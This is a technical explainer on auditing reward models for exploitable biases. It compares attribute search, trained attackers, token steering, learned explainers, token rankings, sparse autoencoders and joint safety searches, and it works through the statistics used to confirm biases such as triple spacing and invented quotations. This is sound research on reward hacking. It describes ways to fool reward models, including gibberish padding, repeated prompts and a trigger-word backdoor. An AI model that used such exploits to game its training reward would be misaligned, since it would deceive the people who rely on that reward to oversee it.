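A search that only followed increases in reward would have preferred spelling errors to doubled words, so the rewards were no evidence that spacing was the right direction. All four attributes look like careless typing, and a language model can make that connection. In this case, mutation worked by trying related ideas until one happened to get a high reward.

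The line began with a single faulty response among the samples. Small models probably produce such faults more often than large ones, so a search that sampled only from a strong model might have had nothing to start from. Another run on the same topic could also easily have missed the bias.

Besides triple spacing, four more of the 17 final candidates never appeared in the sampled responses, including "Hope this helps!" and the checklist for reporting bad behaviour. A language model can't find such attributes in the samples, so it has to generalise from something similar, either in its first proposals or through mutation.

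### Depth against width

Instead of running several rounds of mutation, an auditor could test many more proposals at once. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of testing 320 candidates. The rewrite and judge call counts below are estimates based on the same assumptions as before.

| Search | New candidates | Rewrites | Minimum judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds, 4 mutations per survivor | 64 + 4 × 64 | 11,264 | about 6,800 |
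| Three rounds, 8 mutations per survivor | 64 + 2 × 128 | 10,240 | about 6,100 |
| One round | 320 | 10,240 | about 6,100 |

The one-round search also starts with 64 proposals and has a language model write four variations on each, but it does this before measuring anything. It therefore shows what variation can achieve when the search can't choose which candidates to vary.

The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round and one-round searches. Wang and colleagues judged this from plots of the attributes that passed their final tests. One possible reason is that some attributes take several rounds to reach. The triple-spacing line needed three successive mutations, and a three-round search makes only two.

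The evidence for this ordering is thin. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of the cost, and only six of the 20 topics produced attributes that passed the final tests. If the three configurations were equally good, they would still finish in this order one time in six. Each topic has its own search, so the roughly consistent trend across topics adds some support, but Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more runs. In the abstract of their ICML paper, they report evidence that iteration "outperforms" a one-round search. The weaker wording in the ICLR 2026 listing, that iteration "provides benefits", fits the evidence better.

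Repeated measurement may also explain part of the five-round search's advantage. A candidate that survives all five rounds has been tested on 144 pairs, while the one-round search picks its 10 finalists after testing each candidate on only 32. The one-round search will therefore pick more candidates that were just lucky, and these will fail the final tests. An auditor could check this by measuring the one-round search's candidates a second time, without mutating them.

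Research on evolving computer programs gives more reason for caution about single runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about planning cheap data transfers, the strategy that ranked last on a single run ranked first when they took the best of 40 runs. The best balance between the length and number of runs also varied. On a scheduling task with a tenth of the full budget, one strategy did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and another with 36 runs of 22.

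Comparing methods at equal numbers of candidates can also hide differences in token use. In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolved program took about six times as many tokens as one written from scratch, because its prompt includes earlier programs. When they gave both methods the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on a geometry problem where improving a good program kept producing gains. These margins may be too low, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended.

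This objection to equal candidate counts is weaker in a bias search, because measuring a candidate takes far more compute than proposing one. By the estimates in the table, the five-round search used only about 10% more rewrites than the others. But the geometry problem may be a useful guide to when several rounds help. They are more worthwhile if good candidates lead to better ones, as happened with spacing, than if the strongest biases are already visible in the samples.

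### Diversity-adjusted bias strength

Comparing searches also requires a way to score a whole list of attributes. Adding up their R values would inflate the score of a search that found one bias and described it ten ways. Wang and colleagues therefore use diversity-adjusted bias strength (DABS), which discounts an attribute if it resembles one already counted.

Take the attributes with a judge win rate no higher than a threshold ℓ, and order them from the largest R to the smallest. A language model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The inner product ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ of two embeddings is close to 1 for descriptions with nearly the same meaning and lower for unrelated ones. Then

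DABS(ℓ) = Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) × (1 − the largest ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ for any earlier attribute j).

The top attribute has no earlier one to resemble, so it counts in full. Here is an invented example with ℓ = 0.5:

| Attribute | R | J | Closest earlier match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation from an official | 2.0 | 0.30 | none | 2.00 |
| Invented quotation from an agency | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
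| Triple spaces | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

The total is 2.85, compared with 4.5 for a plain sum, because the second quotation adds almost nothing new.

Lowering ℓ to 0.25 excludes the official's quotation. The agency's quotation then counts in full, and if its similarity to triple spaces is also 0.3, the total is 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2. At ℓ = 0.1 only triple spaces remain, for a total of 1.0. Wang and colleagues plot DABS for every ℓ from 0 to 0.5, so the comparison does not depend on a single threshold. The five-round search again performed best.

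The measure still favours long lists. Ten attributes worth 0.3 points each, with similarities of 0.2, would score 2.46, more than a single bias worth 2 points. It also compares the attributes' descriptions, not their effects. Two attributes could have very different descriptions but raise the reward for the same reason, such as making the response longer.

### Testing what the search can find

A list of discovered biases doesn't show how many the search missed. To study this, Wang and colleagues added known biases to a reward model and checked whether the proposal step would suggest them. They used three attributes that a program can detect by matching text:

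- an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly";
- section headers;
- bulleted or numbered lists.

The test used the same reward model as both the target and the judge. When a response had the attribute, the program added b points to the target's score and subtracted b points from the judge's, so that the two disagreed about the attribute. It also added random noise to both scores, with a spread set by a, to represent everything else that affects a reward.

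In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues kept b fixed for the "Sure" attribute and increased the noise. The language model still proposed relevant attributes when the noise almost hid the added bias. This is useful because weak biases can enter the search, but it also suggests that the scores do little to guide the proposals. The model may just be naming whatever stands out in the text, as Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. An auditor could test this by shuffling the scores among the responses and checking whether the proposals stay much the same.

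The second experiment varied how often the sampled responses contained the attribute. The language model was most likely to propose it when a good share of responses had it and a good share did not. Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. If a share p of responses has the attribute and the model receives k responses to a prompt, the chance that the group includes both kinds is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

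If k = 8, for example, the chance that the sample includes responses both with and without the attribute is 99% when half of all responses have it, 34% when 95% do, and 8% when 1% do. If no responses have the attribute, the chance is zero. The model can still guess the attribute, but it has no examples of it to compare with the other responses.

Each success rate comes from only 10 trials, so the figures are rough. Seven successes out of 10 would have a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89%, and even 10 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate of 72%. The three attributes are also familiar, and a language model might suggest them for almost any set of responses, while strange biases are probably harder to propose.

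Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any "obvious and pervasive biases". That is reasonable for attributes that are common in the samples but not universal. We can infer little from it about rare or absent attributes. The search can reach those only through a lucky guess or a chain of mutations, and the recall test did not include mutation. Wang and colleagues found biases in seven of the 20 topics in the main search, but they don't treat the other 13 as free of bias.

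An auditor can widen the search by sampling from more varied models or adding candidate biases by hand, including those known from other reward models. Running the search twice also gives a rough estimate of how many biases were missed. If one run finds five biases, another finds four and they share two, a standard method from wildlife surveys estimates the total as 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The true number is probably higher, because biases that are easy to find are more likely to turn up in both runs.

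### Signs of a failing search

A search can go wrong well before the final tests, and its records usually contain some warning.

Near-duplicate survivors are a warning sign. If the grouping step merges most of the new mutations, or if 12 of the 16 survivors concern quotations, later rounds will use their judge calls on an idea the search has already found. Selection can also spread candidates that exploit a fault in the measurements. In one of Oved and colleagues' program searches, the scoring code accepted schedules that left out most of the transactions. By the end of the worst run, the 69 best programs all exploited this fault. An auditor can limit the number of survivors from each group or start a new search from different samples.

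Attributes that need large edits are another problem, because the extra text may itself raise the reward. One final candidate added a pretend update in which the model claims to have searched for information and reports the results. The attribute doesn't limit how long or helpful-looking the rewriter can make this passage. It raised the reward by 2.68 points when GPT-5-mini added it, but by only 0.19 with Claude Haiku and 0.67 with Grok. A search with one rewriter can't detect this difference. A program can record how many words each edit adds, and the auditor can try a second rewriter on any candidate whose edits add many more words than its parent's.

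Gains may also vanish on new prompts. Some decline is normal because selection favours lucky measurements, but the measured effect of a real bias should stay above zero. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives an example from searches for the best way to chain language model calls on competition mathematics problems. The searches judged each design on three noisy evaluations. When the researchers evaluated the winning designs ten times, the designs' accuracy on the same problems fell. On new problems, the designs did worse than asking a model several times and taking the most common answer.

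Wang and colleagues' search remeasures the surviving candidates in every round, so an auditor can plot each one's R over time without extra measurements. If most of them fall to around zero at the second measurement, the batches are too small, and more rounds will mainly produce variations on candidates that scored well by chance.

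## Other ways to search: trained attackers, learned explainers and model internals

Wang and colleagues search over attributes, so they can find a bias only if a language model can describe it and a rewriter can add it to a response. Other methods search over whole responses, single words or the reward model's internal activity. They also use different outside checks, and several return individual misjudged responses instead of general descriptions of a bias.

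### Training a model to attack

Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. No one has to suggest what a bad response might look like. The attacker starts as an ordinary small chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training takes about 12 hours on 16 GPUs and uses only the two reward models' scores, not their weights.

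In their simulated experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They used it to relabel a public set of comparisons, then trained two smaller reward models on the new labels, one as the target and the other as the second model. The two differed only in the random order of their training data.

The attacker succeeded on every test prompt, while rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or satire never worked. An ordinary policy trained against the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 7.6% of prompts under the ordinary rule and 1.3% under the strict one, and its responses were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. So an attacker can find serious faults that ordinary training would rarely reach, at least over a run of that length.

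Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading public reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the attacker's response was worse than the one it beat.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

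Four annotators labelled 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The language model judges compared pairs for 128 prompts in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Bukharin and colleagues report a success rate of "over 80%" in their introduction, but only five of these nine figures exceed 80%.

The choice of judge can change the conclusion. An auditor who relied on Llama 405B's 24% alone would have concluded that the 70-billion-parameter model was fairly robust, but people found it easy to fool. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that attacks can deceive a language model judge as well as the reward model. The 70-billion-parameter model is also the only one of the three targets built on Llama, so Llama 405B may share some of its errors. The judges also disagreed about weaker attacks. When Textfooler swapped synonyms to attack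 the Skywork model, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of the attempts as successes, people 20% and Llama 405B 2%.

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, and attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly. Auditing one reward model may therefore reveal little about another.

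These descriptions come from reading the attacks, and nobody has measured them as attributes. Missing punctuation might raise the reward in general, or only when combined with something else the attacker learned to do. An auditor could test this by removing punctuation from ordinary responses and measuring R(A) and J(A).

### When disagreement between reward models is informative

Using a second reward model as the check assumes that a response is probably bad when the two models disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the simulated setting by comparing disagreement with the gold reward. For the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in the gold reward (0.70² = 0.49). For ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement accounted for almost none of it.

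A likely reason is that the two reward models learned from the same labels and differ on ordinary text only by small, mostly random amounts. The attacker moves away from ordinary text until the second model's score falls sharply, and such a large drop is much less likely to be noise. Attacks probably also vary more in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

By this stage, the paper uses the attacker's own objective, R₁ − λR₂, as its measure of disagreement. With λ around 10, that is close to the second model's score with the sign reversed, so the −0.70 mainly shows that attacks with very low scores from the second model tend to be bad.

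A large disagreement can help an auditor find attacks, but a modest one is weak evidence. Training also steers the attacker away from any response that both models wrongly score highly.

### Steering a response towards the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid training an attacker by reinforcement learning. They let the target reward model guide the writing of a response one token at a time. To find a good response with an undeserved low score, they go through these steps:

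1. Start with a policy trained to write the kind of response people prefer.
2. List the five tokens it is most likely to write next.
3. Add each of these to the unfinished response and score the result with the target reward model.
4. Keep a token that gives a low score but is still fairly likely, then repeat.

In symbols, step 4 chooses the token t that minimises

r(x, y + t) − α log π(t),

where y + t is the response so far with t added, π(t) is the policy's probability for t, and α sets how much fluency matters. (The paper has a plus sign before α, but that would favour unlikely tokens, contrary to the stated aim of keeping the text fluent.)

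Suppose one token has probability 0.5 and gives a reward of 1, while another has probability 0.1 and gives a reward of −1. With α = 1 the totals are 1.69 and 1.30, so the method picks the less likely token. With α = 2 they are 2.39 and 3.61, and it picks the more likely one.

Pathmanathan and Huang search for bad responses with high scores. They train another policy on comparisons with the labels reversed, then choose tokens that raise the reward.

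Most of the outside check comes from the choice of policy. A policy that has learned to refuse dangerous requests should still refuse them when the reward model steers its wording. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 then rate how harmful the steered responses are, to confirm that steering has not turned good responses bad or bad ones good. The reward model fails if it scores a steered good response below the original bad one.

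Pathmanathan and Huang tried this on reward models they had trained on two public safety data sets, with 512 test examples from each. They compared it with random edits and with asking a language model to vary attributes chosen in advance. Steering was better than either at finding good responses with low scores. It had no such advantage for bad responses with high scores, which the simpler methods also found. Steering found more of these when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

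One of their examples is a request for help attacking a bank's computers. The reward model gives two responses that outline methods 3.28 and 2.08, and gives a steered refusal −1.21. That ordering is plainly wrong on safety, but the refusal is full of misspellings and stray capital letters, so it may deserve some of its low score. The check covers harmfulness but not writing quality, so it would count the whole drop as the reward model's error.

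The method also has the reward model score unfinished text, which it did not see in training. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as an imperfect but workable shortcut. With five candidates per token, a 200-token response requires 1,000 scores, but the method needs no rewriter and no judge until the end. They acknowledge that it finds failures without explaining them, so someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

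### Training a model to explain scores

He and colleagues train a small language model, the explainer, to read two responses and describe the behaviours that led the target reward model to prefer one of them. Their two-way test of adding and removing a behaviour provides the training signal.

Training has two stages. In the first, the explainer learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs, which teaches it to name single, editable behaviours. In the second, it explains another 4,000 pairs, four times each, and a rewriter tests the explanations. For each pair, He and colleagues put the explanations that passed both tests into a set M⁺ and an equal number of the others into a set M⁻. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is

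−log σ( β [ log(π(M⁺)/π₀(M⁺)) − log(π(M⁻)/π₀(M⁻)) ] ),

where π is the explainer's probability for a set, π₀ is its probability before this stage, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the explainer becomes more likely to produce the explanations that passed and less likely to produce the others.

He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each pair. The table shows what share of the explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests.

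| Target reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer after stage 1 | Explainer after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Any change in the expected direction, however small, counts as a pass. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests, so the fixed list did no better than chance. The trained explainer did clearly better, but more than half of its explanations still failed.

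The explainer was better at describing which response the reward model would prefer. Given only an explanation from it and the two responses, a judge picked the response FsfairX scored higher 92% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o's explanations. This task is easier because a description can match the higher-scoring response without being the reason for its score.

To find biases, He and colleagues explained 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which people had preferred the other response. GPT-5.5 then merged the survivors into six suspected biases:

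- padding a response without adding substance;
- using polished or technical language to seem expert;
- repeating the user's own details back to them;
- broadening the answer beyond the question;
- sounding more decisive than the content warrants;
- adding precise statements of uncertainty to seem credible.

They illustrate the last one with a user who asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model. The plain answer is "around 70%". The altered answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", which nothing in the question supports.

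Requiring that people preferred the other response is a weaker test than requiring a judge win rate below one half. Suppose people reject the longer of two responses because it contains a factual error, but the reward model prefers it, and the two-way test shows that padding raises the reward. Padding then meets both conditions, although this pair doesn't show that people dislike padding. Measuring J(A) for each of the six biases would show whether it also passes the stricter test. The sample is also small. If the reward model agreed with people on three quarters of the 50 pairs, only 12 or 13 pairs could have supplied any biases.

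Some of the six were also predictable. The prompt used to get training explanations from GPT-4o lists unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence among the possible shortcuts. The explainer's training data also included the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built to test for length, jargon and other known biases. Repeating the user's details and broadening the answer are more likely to be real discoveries.

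He and colleagues also summarised RM-Mistral-7B's preferences more generally, in 15 descriptions drawn from 100 pairs. One describes a preference for plain answers without digression, and another a preference for background and implications beyond the question. Both may be true for different kinds of prompt, but an auditor who doesn't know which kinds can't use them to predict how the model will score a new response.

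*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) uses a more direct prompt. A reviewer model receives several responses to each question with their scores. The prompt instructs the model to look for reward hacking and to write "negative rubrics", which are descriptions of flaws that make the higher-scoring responses worse. It also lists typical flaws to look for, such as inflated length and formulaic openings.

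Wang and colleagues, by contrast, hide the purpose and reverse the scores in their proposal step. Stating the purpose may make the reviewer more likely to report familiar flaws. The same model also proposes the flaw and decides that it is harmful. An auditor could still use its rubrics as starting candidates and measure them with separate edits and a separate judge.

### Scoring every possible word

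A search that relies on a language model's suggestions can miss biases the model does not suggest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoid this by testing every possible response, which is feasible when responses are limited to a single token. They used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as a response to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word.

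Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "LOVE" at the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other put "freedom" at the top and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety training data, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

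As an outside check, they used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A reward model and the website had an average τ of 0.29, meaning they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Two reward models had an average τ of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

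The largest disagreements included "Black people", which the website's visitors ranked around 200th and the reward models ranked around 6,600th on average. Visitors also ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th. The second difference is hard to call an error because the visitors are not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. The check is more useful for revealing patterns, such as low scores for identity groups, than for deciding where any one item should rank.

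The reward models also tended to favour common words. This is partly because positive words are more common, but the effect remained in several models after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. For "the worst thing ever", the effect was still significant in eight of the ten models.

There are too many longer responses to test them all, so Christian and colleagues start with a string of placeholder tokens and replace them using the reward model's gradients, which estimate how each change would affect the score. This requires access to the model's weights. With one reward model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, while a short string containing the word in bold markup (double asterisks) scored 9.05. Longer searches mostly produced ungrammatical strings that a trained policy is unlikely to write.

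The word rankings can also help in choosing a second reward model. Christian and colleagues found some evidence that reward models built from the same base language model resemble each other more than their benchmark positions suggest. An attacker that relies on disagreement between reward models should therefore find more of it if the second model is built from a different base.

### Searching the reward model's internal features

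A reward model represents a response internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number usually reflects several unrelated properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts a list h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, then uses z to reconstruct h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes entries of z to zero. Each entry, or feature, then often responds to one recognisable property, such as a numbered list or an apology.

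Researchers have used these features in several ways:

- In *SAFER* (2025), they pass chosen and rejected responses from a safety data set through a reward model and look for features related to safety.
- In *SteerRM* (2026), they write pairs of responses that differ in format or style, then identify the features that respond to format.
- In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), they build the autoencoder into a new reward model, so that each score comes from a small number of features that a person can inspect.

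*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from failures rather than a suspected property. The researchers alter both responses in a pair, trying to preserve their meaning, until the reward model reverses its preference. One method rewords the parts of the text that most affect the score. Another adds a stock phrase, and a third adds a trigger word to the prompt given to a deliberately corrupted reward model.

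For each feature j, they then measure the difference between the two responses,

dⱼ = | zⱼ(y⁺) − zⱼ(y⁻) |,

and call the feature unstable if the average of dⱼ changes by more than a set amount when they alter the pairs. A simple classifier could use these features to detect altered pairs that had reversed the preference. The same contrast was nearly invisible in the reward model's raw activations.

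Some of the alterations are less harmless than the method assumes. In one example, the researchers add a warning to a correct answer about the Declaration of Independence, saying that the response "may be harmful or misleading". They add a statement to a wrong answer saying that the response is helpful and safe. A reader who did not know the date might reasonably trust the wrong answer more, so the reversal may reflect the meaning of the added sentences rather than an unreliable feature.

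An auditor can switch off a feature inside the reward model and see how the score changes. Unlike editing the text, this cannot accidentally alter the response's length or tone. But a change in score shows only that the feature affects the score. To call the feature a bias, the auditor still has to work out what it represents and get an outside judgment that it makes responses worse. The method also requires the reward model's weights and a good autoencoder for that model, and it can miss properties that the autoencoder does not represent as separate features.

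### Failures that the policy shares

A reward model's error matters less if the policy never writes a response that would exploit it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the reward model and the policy together on safety. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request, then writes one harmful and one safe response to it. The reward model scores both responses. Separately, the policy answers the request, and a judge rates its answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful).

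| | Reward model penalises harmful content | Reward model rewards harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Policy answers safely | No failure | Reward model failure |
| Policy answers harmfully | Policy failure | Joint failure |

Joint failures are the most serious, because further training would reinforce what the policy already does wrong.

The search adapts as it goes. Each component of a request has a weight that determines how often the search uses it. After a successful attack, the search multiplies the weights of the components involved by

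1 + 0.2 × (judge's score / 5) + 0.2 × min(reward / 40, 1).

An answer with the maximum harm score and a reward of 20 would raise the weights by 30%. Each weight is capped at 0.15 to prevent a few successful components from dominating the search. The search also gives more weight to related components.

Liang and colleagues tested a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a Skywork reward model with 4 billion. Over nine hours they generated 4,000 samples and found a vulnerability 63.5% of the time. This rate appears to combine all three kinds of failure, so it probably overstates the rate of joint failure. After they retrained both models on these findings, a second search succeeded 4.3% of the time. The models became much more resistant to the same kind of attack, but a search built from the same components is unlikely to reveal weaknesses elsewhere.

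They checked the judge more thoroughly than most. Three security researchers labelled 100 of its verdicts and agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. A judge from another company agreed at similar rates. But whether a response gives harmful help is a fairly clear question, so these results do not show that a judge would be as reliable about flattery or padding.

### Choosing a search method

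The methods differ most in the check they apply and in what an auditor has at the end.

| Method | Searches over | Outside check | Access needed | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute search | Descriptions of responses | Language model judge | Scores | Descriptions with measured effects |
| Trained attacker | Whole responses | Second reward model, then people or judges | Scores | Bad responses with high scores |
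| Guided writing | The next token | Policy of known tendency, then judges | Scores for unfinished text | Misjudged responses of both kinds |
| Trained explainer | Reasons for a preference | Human choice on the original pair | Scores | Descriptions that passed two-way edits |
| Word search | Every token | Public human rankings | Scores, plus gradients for longer text | Ranked words and odd strings |
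| Sparse autoencoder | Internal features | None built in | Weights and internal activity | Features that need interpreting |
| Joint safety search | Harmful requests | Safety judge | Scores and the policy | Requests sorted by which model failed |

Individual failures are the most convenient result for retraining a reward model, because each one can become a new training comparison. A trained attacker or guided writing can produce many of them without anyone having to identify the underlying bias. The auditor should still have people check a sample, since training on a case wrongly marked as a failure would introduce a new error into the reward model.

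General descriptions are better for deciding whether a preference is really a bias, because a person can read one, such as "adds an invented quotation from an official", disagree with the judge, and test the claim on new prompts. Attribute search suits this task better because it directly measures the judge's view of each attribute. A trained explainer becomes more efficient if the auditor has thousands of pairs to explain for the same reward model, because once trained, it can propose explanations without new edits.

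The two kinds of search can also be combined. Wang and colleagues' proposal step depends on what appears in its sampled responses, and ordinary models almost never produce the strange, high-scoring text that a trained attacker writes. An auditor could add some of the attacker's responses to those samples, have a language model describe what they share, and then measure R(A) and J(A) for each description.

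## Confirming the candidates and reading the results

A search keeps attributes that measured well, and some of them did so by luck. The measurements used to select the attributes can't also serve as evidence for them, so the auditor has to measure them again on prompts that the search never used.

The candidates need confirming because the search tests so many attributes. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 independent tests of effects that don't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search measures 320 attributes per topic, so about 16 could pass a 5% test by chance.

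### Three sets of prompts and a manual check

Wang and colleagues split each topic's prompts into training, validation and test sets, and their candidates go through four stages:

1. The search proposes and measures attributes on the training prompts and sends up to 10 finalists per topic to the next stage.
2. Three rewriters add each finalist to responses to the validation prompts. A finalist stays if its pooled R is above 0, its pooled J is below 0.5, and both results are significant at 5% after a correction for the number of finalists. This usually leaves between zero and five per topic.
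3. Wang and colleagues read the remaining candidates, merge any that mean the same thing and remove any that people would not find undesirable.
4. They measure the final list on the test prompts.

The test needs its own prompts because validation also selects candidates, and so favours those that scored well by chance. The manual check comes before the test so that nobody can drop or reword a candidate after seeing its final result.

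### The significance tests

For each rewriter, a one-sided t-test asks whether the average change in reward is far enough above zero to rule out chance. If the n pairs have an average change m and a standard deviation s, then

t = m / (s / √n),

and the p-value is the probability of a t at least this large if the true average were zero. The test for the judge works the same way but looks for a win rate below 0.5. A one-sided test ignores strong results in the wrong direction, which suits a definition that requires R above 0 and J below 0.5.

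One candidate from the Python topic adds a "Notes:" section to the documentation inside the code, listing assumptions and special cases. Each rewriter supplied roughly 250 pairs. The changes in reward, with p-values worked out from the published intervals, were:

- GPT-5-mini: +0.77 ± 0.42, p about 0.0002
- Claude Haiku 4.5: +0.56 ± 0.38, p about 0.002
- Grok 4.1 Fast: +0.26 ± 0.35, p about 0.07

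To combine the three results, Wang and colleagues use a partial conjunction test, which asks whether at least two of the three rewriters show the effect. One rewriter might be making a mistake, so they don't want a single rewriter to be able to establish a bias or to veto one. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, explain the general recipe, which is to ignore the smallest p-values and test the rest. For N tests and a requirement of at least u real effects, the version that Dror and colleagues recommend for related tests is

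p = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value).

With N = 3 and u = 2, this is twice the second-smallest p-value. To see why it is doubled, suppose that at most one rewriter really shows the effect, so at least two of the p-values reflect only chance. The second-smallest p-value can be 0.002 or lower only if at least one of those two is, and the probability of that is at most 2 × 0.002 = 0.004.

The Bonferroni correction then multiplies the result by the number of candidates tested, to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. There were 17, so the "Notes:" section ends with

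0.002 × 2 × 17 = 0.068,

and it fails, because Wang and colleagues require a value below 0.01. (Their table gives 0.074, since the unrounded p-value is slightly above 0.002.) The multiplier is 17 and not the thousands of attributes that the search tried, because only 17 ever reached the test prompts.

The three rewriters edit the same responses, so their results are related, which makes some ways of combining their p-values wrong. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 tests, some of them correlated, in which there were no real effects. Counting the significant results overstated the number of real effects in 94% of runs. Fisher's method, which assumes that the tests are independent, overstated it in 23% of runs, and the formula above overstated it in 5%.

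Validation is weaker on this point because it pools the rewriters. A large effect from one rewriter can then be enough for a candidate to pass, as happened with the long TikTok bullets. Pooling also overstates the effective sample size if the test treats three edits of one response as independent. With a correlation of about 0.5 between rewriters, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the calculated one.

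### What the audit found

The audit of Skywork-V2-8B covered 20 topics. Seven of them produced the 17 candidates, and 10 of these passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six that passed and two that failed, with the range across the three rewriters.

| Attribute and topic | Change in reward | Judge win rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces (political opinions) | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 | Passed |
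| Uncited quotation from a named official (made-up events) | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Passed |
| Claim to "continuously learn" (the model's consciousness) | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Passed |
| Explanations in brackets (the model's consciousness) | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 | Passed |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional (conspiracy theories) | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Passed |
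| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism (conspiracy theories) | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | Passed |
| "Hope this helps!" (Python debugging) | +0.88 to +0.96 | 0.50 | Failed on the judge |
| A "What would change my view" sentence (political opinions) | +1.71 to +3.08 | 0.33 to 0.59 | Failed on the judge |

The other four that passed were the disclaimer about political objectivity, the checklist for reporting bad behaviour, encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory, and a description of the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught.

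Wang and colleagues describe their Bonferroni correction once as a correction per topic and once as multiplying the p-values by 17. The published values match the second description. By their figures, the same 10 candidates would also pass with a correction per topic or with Holm's procedure, a less strict correction that Dror and colleagues recommend.

The seven failures don't prove that the search was picking up noise, because the final test is stricter than validation. It requires two rewriters and a threshold of 0.01, and some candidates failed it despite large average effects. The pretend search for information, for example, got most of its gain from GPT-5-mini's edits, and its corrected p-value for the reward was 0.021.

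"Hope this helps!" passed validation, which required a judge win rate significantly below 0.5, but then scored exactly 0.50 with all three rewriters. Ties could explain the difference. Suppose the judge gave 750 verdicts in validation, of which 740 were ties and 10 went against the phrase. The win rate would be 0.493, and because nearly all the verdicts were identical, the standard error would be only 0.002. The t-test would then give a p-value below 0.001 for a preference too small to matter. An auditor can avoid this by also requiring a minimum margin, such as a win rate of 0.45 or lower.

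The triple-spacing result is the best supported of the 10, with the lowest judge win rate and similar effects from all three rewriters. It also has the clearest limits, because the effect changes sign from topic to topic. The 95% interval excluded zero in 18 of the 20 topics, so the reward model responds to spacing in nearly every topic.

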